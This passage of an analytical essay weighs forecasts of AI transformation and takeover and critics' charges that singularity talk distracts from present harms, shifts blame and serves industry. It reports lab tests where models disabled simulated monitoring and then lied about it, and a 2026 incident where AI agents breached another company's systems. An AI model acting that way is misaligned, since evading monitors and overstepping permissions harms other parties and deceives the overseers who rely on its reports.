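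The relevant abilities include "situational awareness", which means only that a system can use information about itself, such as whether somebody is testing it, though the term sounds like consciousness. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) also includes it among the preconditions for dangerous power-seeking. Bengio and colleagues state that they define all the abilities by what a system observably does, without assuming that it is conscious or can feel.

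They found that experts disagree widely. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Their own judgement in February 2026 was that AI showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not enough to allow a loss of control. In laboratory tests, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" had switched off simulated monitoring and then made false statements about it. But agents still failed at long tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computers.

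Parts of this assessment soon became outdated. Bengio and colleagues said agents could reliably do some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By May, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model was succeeding 80% of the time in METR's tests on tasks that take about three hours. The Hugging Face breach in July involved real barriers rather than simulated ones, but it wasn't a loss of control by the definition above, because OpenAI could shut the agents down.

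### What forecasters were asked

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AI experts estimated how AI would rank among history's technologies by 2040. On average, they gave it a 35% chance of ranking with electricity, 24% with agriculture and 11% with the rise of humans. The last two probabilities add up to 35%, which is roughly their probability of transformative AI in Karnofsky's sense by that date.

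The median expert also gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and expected this to happen in 2050, if it happens. Under the institute's definition, AGI is still a product people can buy. It is a commercially available system that outperforms highly skilled professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

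*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a panel's forecasts of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and at 10% if it progresses rapidly. Experts gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause a smaller disaster, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage.

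Neither summary includes a forecast of machine takeover, and the 10% is not one. A war fought with AI weapons could kill a tenth of humanity while humans remained in command, and a takeover without bloodshed wouldn't count as a catastrophe under that definition. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes an earlier survey about another subject, AI-driven research and the explosion in capabilities it might cause.

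The panel came closer to forecasting a coup carried out with AI. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert gives about a 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. But democracies can also collapse without AI, so this isn't the probability that somebody will use AI to seize power.

The smallest of these probabilities also need caution, because the wording of a question can greatly change the answers. In a 2023 survey by the same institute, the median estimate of the risk of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages and about 750,000 times lower when they answered in the form "1 in X".

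### How far the two can be separated

Many researchers have good reasons to think that transformation would make takeover possible. Carlsmith's first premise describes systems that could probably transform the economy. Bengio and colleagues note that the danger from a system grows with the importance of what it is connected to, the ways it can act and the permissions people give it. A society that let AI run its power stations, banks and laboratories would increase all three.

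But a possible result is not a certain one. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 60% chance of transformation, a 20% chance of takeover if it happens and a 1% chance if it doesn't. The overall chance of takeover is then

0.60 × 0.20 + 0.40 × 0.01 = 0.124

or about 12%. If the transformation came, this person should raise their estimate from 12% to 20%, not to 100%. The numbers are invented, but they show how two claims can be connected and still need separate evidence. A transformed society might also be better at defending itself, if it had trustworthy AI systems to watch the others.

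People could also lose control without any machine gaining it. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), disruption by AI could be enough. For example, thousands of AI agents, each trying to make money for a different owner, might attack one another's accounts until the banks could no longer tell who owned what. Wages would stop, shops would close and the government couldn't pay its police. Nobody, including the agents, would control the economy.

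## What singularity talk does to public opinion and policy

Many critics care less about whether machines will ever take over than about what talk of the singularity does to people now. They make four charges against it:

1. It diverts attention from harms that AI already causes.
2. It makes a future of superintelligent machines seem inevitable.
3. It moves responsibility from companies to machines.
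4. It serves the people who sell AI.

All four claims appear in O'Sullivan's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025), an essay in the magazine *Noema* by a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork. Each is about cause and effect, so the evidence has to show that singularity talk changed what people thought or did. An alarming headline or an executive's boast isn't enough. Most of the research concerns stories about human extinction or loss of control, which overlap only partly with the singularity, since some people, such as Altman, expect the singularity to go well.

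### Attention to present harms

O'Sullivan's main example is the Amazon warehouse worker whose handheld device sets each route and monitors bathroom breaks. He argues that people who debate whether a future AI might eliminate humanity are not discussing that worker, or the content moderators, mostly in poorer countries, who look at images of child abuse so that AI systems can learn to filter them. The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, adds fraud, deepfakes and the violation of artists' copyright to these harms. He cites Jack Stilgoe, a science policy expert at University College London, who thinks that claims about existential threats may create a smokescreen for such dangers, whether or not anyone intends it.

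*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out the steps in this argument. In one version, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, which then distract people from present harms. The paper offers a simpler explanation, in which ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the faster development that followed made people worry about existential risk. Even if the talk did increase investment, that would not necessarily distract people from present harms such as biased algorithms.

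Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings that AI threatens humanity distract the public from its immediate harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three online experiments they ran with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about immediate harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in how they were written.

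Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how much impact each would have if it happened. The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same headlines changed ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group. A dash means the article gives no figure.

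| Rating of immediate harms | First experiment (3,000 people, US) | Second experiment (3,000 people, US and UK) | Third experiment (4,800 people, US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact if they happen (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the 0.42-point fall supports the critics. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if all of them were false, three or four would be likely to look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the fall narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. It did not recur in the third experiment, whose published figures make a true fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely.

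The title of the article is still too strong. In the University of Zurich's press release, Hoes says only that discussing long-term risks does "not automatically" make people less alert to present problems. Her participants read five headlines once, which is very different from years of news coverage. The third experiment partly repeated the first two, but the same team ran it, and all three predate the incidents of 2026.

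Ratings also have no fixed total, so someone can give both bias and extinction an eight. But a parliamentary committee that spends six of its ten days of hearings on extinction has four left for everything else, even if every member still considers bias very serious. A survey experiment cannot show which story an editor dropped, whom the lobbyists met or what a ministry cut from its budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (September 2026), a review, treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open the questions of agenda-setting, funding and regulatory attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can obscure documented harms.

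Other research suggests that talk of extinction engages the public less than critics fear. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern about AI rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. They think extinction stories are less engaging because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and don't see themselves in the story. The researchers work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, so they had a practical reason to find out which messages work.

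Polls also show that people worry about ordinary things such as jobs. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 51% of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 15% of AI experts. The survey also found that 64% of the public expected fewer jobs, compared with 39% of the experts, but people can fear for their jobs without having heard of the singularity.

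As a claim about what individuals think, the first charge is unsupported.

### Changed words and changed decisions

The effect on institutions is harder to establish. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) argue that the story of catastrophic AI is "materializing in policy decisions". In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about the "risk of extinction from AI" to the European Parliament. A year later Yoshua Bengio became chair of a working group on the Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In California the Center for AI Safety, which had issued the extinction warning, helped draft SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety tests and made companies liable for catastrophic harm.

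These examples show different degrees of influence. In von der Leyen's case, the influence was on what a politician said. Bengio's appointment gave someone worried about extinction a say in the rules. The bill came closest to a major decision, but the governor vetoed it. Bareis and colleagues argue that ties between Vice President JD Vance and the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen also helped move existential risk to the centre of American policy. This is unconvincing, because Andreessen's firm fought the Californian bill.

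O'Sullivan's firmer examples are government decisions. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 placed its strictest duties on the largest models, Britain set up a taskforce on extreme risks that is now part of its AI Security Institute, and the European Union's AI Act includes a section on future systemic risks. But Trump had revoked Biden's order almost a year before the essay appeared, and O'Sullivan concedes that the European law also tries to regulate present harms. Britain did spend money on extreme risks, but that isn't evidence that the money would otherwise have gone to protecting warehouse workers.

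According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords called apocalyptic concerns about AI exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, although a committee would not rule out catastrophe. The paper adds that even a focus on immediate harms can miss AI's effects in poorer countries, and mentions misinformation in Kenya.

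"Super intelligence" entered official language on September 29, 2026, when Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements. Each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and accept outside audits and oversight by an independent committee of its board.

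Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes an executive order directing the federal government to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" wherever the law allows. Officials have 60 days to propose a definition. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the White House's explanation that today's technologies "far exceed what was envisioned" when scientists first spoke of artificial intelligence. The White House also praises these systems for amplifying human ingenuity. The new official term therefore covers existing products that help people, which is much less than "superintelligence" usually means.

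The United States and China used different names for their talks on AI. A few days before the accord, Washington announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, according to Axios, but Beijing called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement, The Express Tribune reported.

The accord's commitments would stay the same if it said "AI" wherever it says "super intelligence". The companies would still have to watch for dangers in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that their models don't break into other people's systems. The Hugging Face breach was this kind of problem, and the commitments would be useful even if no singularity came. The accord does not list biased hiring, surveillance or working conditions among its areas of concern, which fits O'Sullivan's complaint, but an agreement about dangerous capabilities might have left them out whatever it was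 called.

The definition of "super intelligence" could matter more than the accord, for example if Congress later used the term in a law. If it meant systems that outperform people at everything, the law would cover nothing now on sale, but if it meant any advanced model, the law would cover the products of most of the companies that signed the accord.

Officials have adopted some of the vocabulary and made some decisions about extreme risks, but neither fact shows that a measure against a present harm lost time, money or votes as a result. The first charge is therefore untested for institutions. Testing it would require tracing what happened to particular bills and budgets.

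### Inevitability

O'Sullivan calls the second effect the manufacture of inevitability. Executives, he writes, talk about AGI as if it were bound to arrive, so a choice made by a few companies looks like a force of nature. Since the middle of the last century, forecasters have been promising that human-level AI is a couple of decades away. In his view, that timescale is useful because it is near enough to justify huge investments but far enough away to put off questions of accountability. The prediction then attracts money and researchers that help make it come true.

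Ball complains in Prospect of a story that presents technical progress as a law of nature. The Conversation (2026) links such stories to "autonomous technology", the political theorist Langdon Winner's 1977 term for the idea that machines have taken on a life of their own. It also quotes the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, which describes the promise of AGI as "the argument to end all arguments".

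Failed forecasts don't show that the forecasters' dates served a purpose. O'Sullivan's account of how a prediction attracts money is more persuasive, but it could apply to any technology that investors believe in, including ones that later work.

People can also believe that superintelligence is possible without believing that nobody can stop it. Almost 34,000 people signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and they would have had little reason to do so if they thought the outcome was certain. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who fear superintelligence as much as anyone, called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the "if" leaves open the possibility of not building it. The charge of inevitability fits Altman better, since he wrote that "the takeoff has started".

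The rhetoric of inevitability is easy to document, but its effect on the public is untested. An experiment could give one group a report that AGI "will arrive" and another a report that certain companies "plan to build" it, then ask both groups whether laws could prevent AGI and whether they would sign a petition. Hoes and Gilardi included petitions and support for AI policies in parts of their study, but in their article they judge distraction only by the three ratings.

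### Who gets the blame

The charge about responsibility has better evidence, at least on language. Ball objects to reports that OpenAI's agents had "gone rogue", and to an independent report on the breach, commissioned by OpenAI, that describes the agents in office terms such as "coordinators", "recruiters" and "workstreams". The linguist Brigitte Nerlich points out that the commissioned report gives the companies no similar role, such as "principal investigators" bound by norms and ethics.

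Bareis and colleagues found the same gap in academic work. In September 2024 they searched two large databases for papers on AI and existential risk and closely read the 81 that met their criteria. Many of the papers compared AI with people or defined dangerous AI by consciousness, sentience or autonomy. Almost none discussed who owned the systems, who paid for them or where the chips and data came from. The researchers acknowledge that critical authors seem to publish elsewhere, so the sample doesn't represent all scholarship, but it is still good evidence that much of this literature treats AI as an agent acting on its own.

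It is less clear whether such language changes whom people blame. In *Are the robots taking over?*, Hilliard, Kazim and Ledain (2024) cite evidence that people feel less moral outrage when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does, and that they seem not to blame the algorithm's makers. Two of the three work for a company that sells AI governance. The paper's explanation is that an algorithm is not sentient and so cannot discriminate on purpose. If so, the makers escape blame even when nobody thinks the machine has a mind. Talk of machines with wills might restore the outrage but direct it at the machine.

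Official documents count against the charge. The accord, which has "Super Intelligence" in its title, states that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". SB 1047, which Bareis and colleagues describe as alarmist, would have made companies legally liable. Its drafters saw the possibility of catastrophe as a reason to hold companies responsible.

The Conversation recommends not making AI the subject of a sentence when it is a tool, and choosing verbs such as "calculate" over "imagine". This advice suits a payroll program but works less well for the breach, because "OpenAI attacked Hugging Face" suggests that the company meant to do it. A longer version, "OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face after OpenAI ran them with safeguards turned off", includes both the behaviour and the people who allowed it.

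The third charge is therefore partly supported. Writers do leave companies out of their accounts, but the evidence that this leads readers or officials to excuse those companies is indirect and mixed.

### Who profits

O'Sullivan attributes all of this to profit. If a company is building humanity's last invention, investors may stop asking when it will make money, and he thinks this helps to explain why Microsoft put $13 billion into OpenAI. Executives who warn of extinction also make themselves look like the only people responsible enough to prevent it. Ball makes a milder argument. He thinks that Jacob Coxon and many others who issue such warnings believe them, but that the alarm can still help sell the technology, since anything able to wipe out civilisation must be very powerful.

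Ball's version is plausible because it doesn't require anyone to be lying. But warnings can also cost a company money by inviting regulation. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, which suggests that talk of catastrophe doesn't reliably work in their favour. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* notes that companies' recent statements show strong concern about immediate harms that could damage their brands. It grants that executives who argue for self-regulation could distract from present harms, but they can do so without mentioning extinction.

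The accord gave the companies something close to self-regulation. Business Standard notes that it creates no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method, and leaves the companies to develop standards together. This is probably less burdensome for them than a law, though according to the accord it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later. We can't tell from the document whether the terms would have been stricter if nobody had spoken of superintelligence.

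O'Sullivan's version also risks explaining anything an executive might say. On that view, an executive who promises wonders is selling the product, one who predicts disaster is advertising its power, and one who plays down the danger is protecting sales. A fairer test would compare a company's orders or share price after its executives issue warnings with the same figures after it releases a product. Companies can clearly benefit from singularity talk, but the claim that it helps them on balance is untested.

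### Scepticism can mislead too

Companies can also profit from doubt. From the 1950s, tobacco companies claimed that scientists had not settled whether smoking caused cancer, to delay government regulation. Fossil fuel companies later did much the same with global warming. The AI industry could use this strategy too, because it has large companies, a profitable product and plenty of real uncertainty to exploit. By 2018, Eric Schmidt of Google's parent company and Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook had publicly said they were sceptical about superintelligence, while their companies did research on AGI. Jensen Huang, whose company sells the chips that AI runs on, calls talk of a singularity "made up", but his company signed the accord on "Super Intelligence".

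Some academics also had a motive to play down superintelligence. After early promises about AI were not met, a critical report in 1973 led Britain to cut its funding for the field sharply, and researchers had reason to fear that more hype would lead to more cuts. None of this shows that the sceptics are insincere, and in 2018 there was little sign of an organised campaign like the tobacco industry's. Huang and Altman both have motives, which is a reason to ask each of them for evidence.

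Sceptics can also set the wrong standard of proof. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) criticises an editorial in *Nature* that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" because AI poses risks today. The title refers to the idea that the worse a possible disaster is, the lower its probability must be before people can safely ignore it. This principle doesn't determine how much time governments should spend on the risk of extinction.

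Reassurance about AI can easily go too far. Hilliard and colleagues conclude that the threat of AI taking over completely is low, citing forecasts in which superforecasters gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction and AI experts gave it 3%. But those forecasts were about extinction rather than takeover, and a 3% chance of extinction is not reassuring.

Mockery may also lead people to overlook real events. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could drive humanity extinct, he pointed to the Hugging Face breach, and Ball thinks the interviewer should have replied, "That's all you've got?" Ball is right that the breach is very weak evidence that AI could cause extinction. But he then argues, relying on the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, that the AI was never out of control because its operators could have switched it off at any time, "had they been paying attention". They weren't, so being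 able to switch it off didn't prevent the attack. A reader who concluded from Ball's column that the whole affair was a fantasy would miss a real attack on another company.

Bareis and colleagues face a similar problem when they call existential risks speculative "wishful worries" that policymakers need not prioritise. Their literature search ended almost two years before the breach, so it does not cover what agents did in 2026. Still, neither they nor Ball denies that AI is dangerous, and the claim that mockery makes readers dismiss real incidents is untested. An experiment like Hoes and Gilardi's could test this by having people read a sceptical column before a factual report of the breach.
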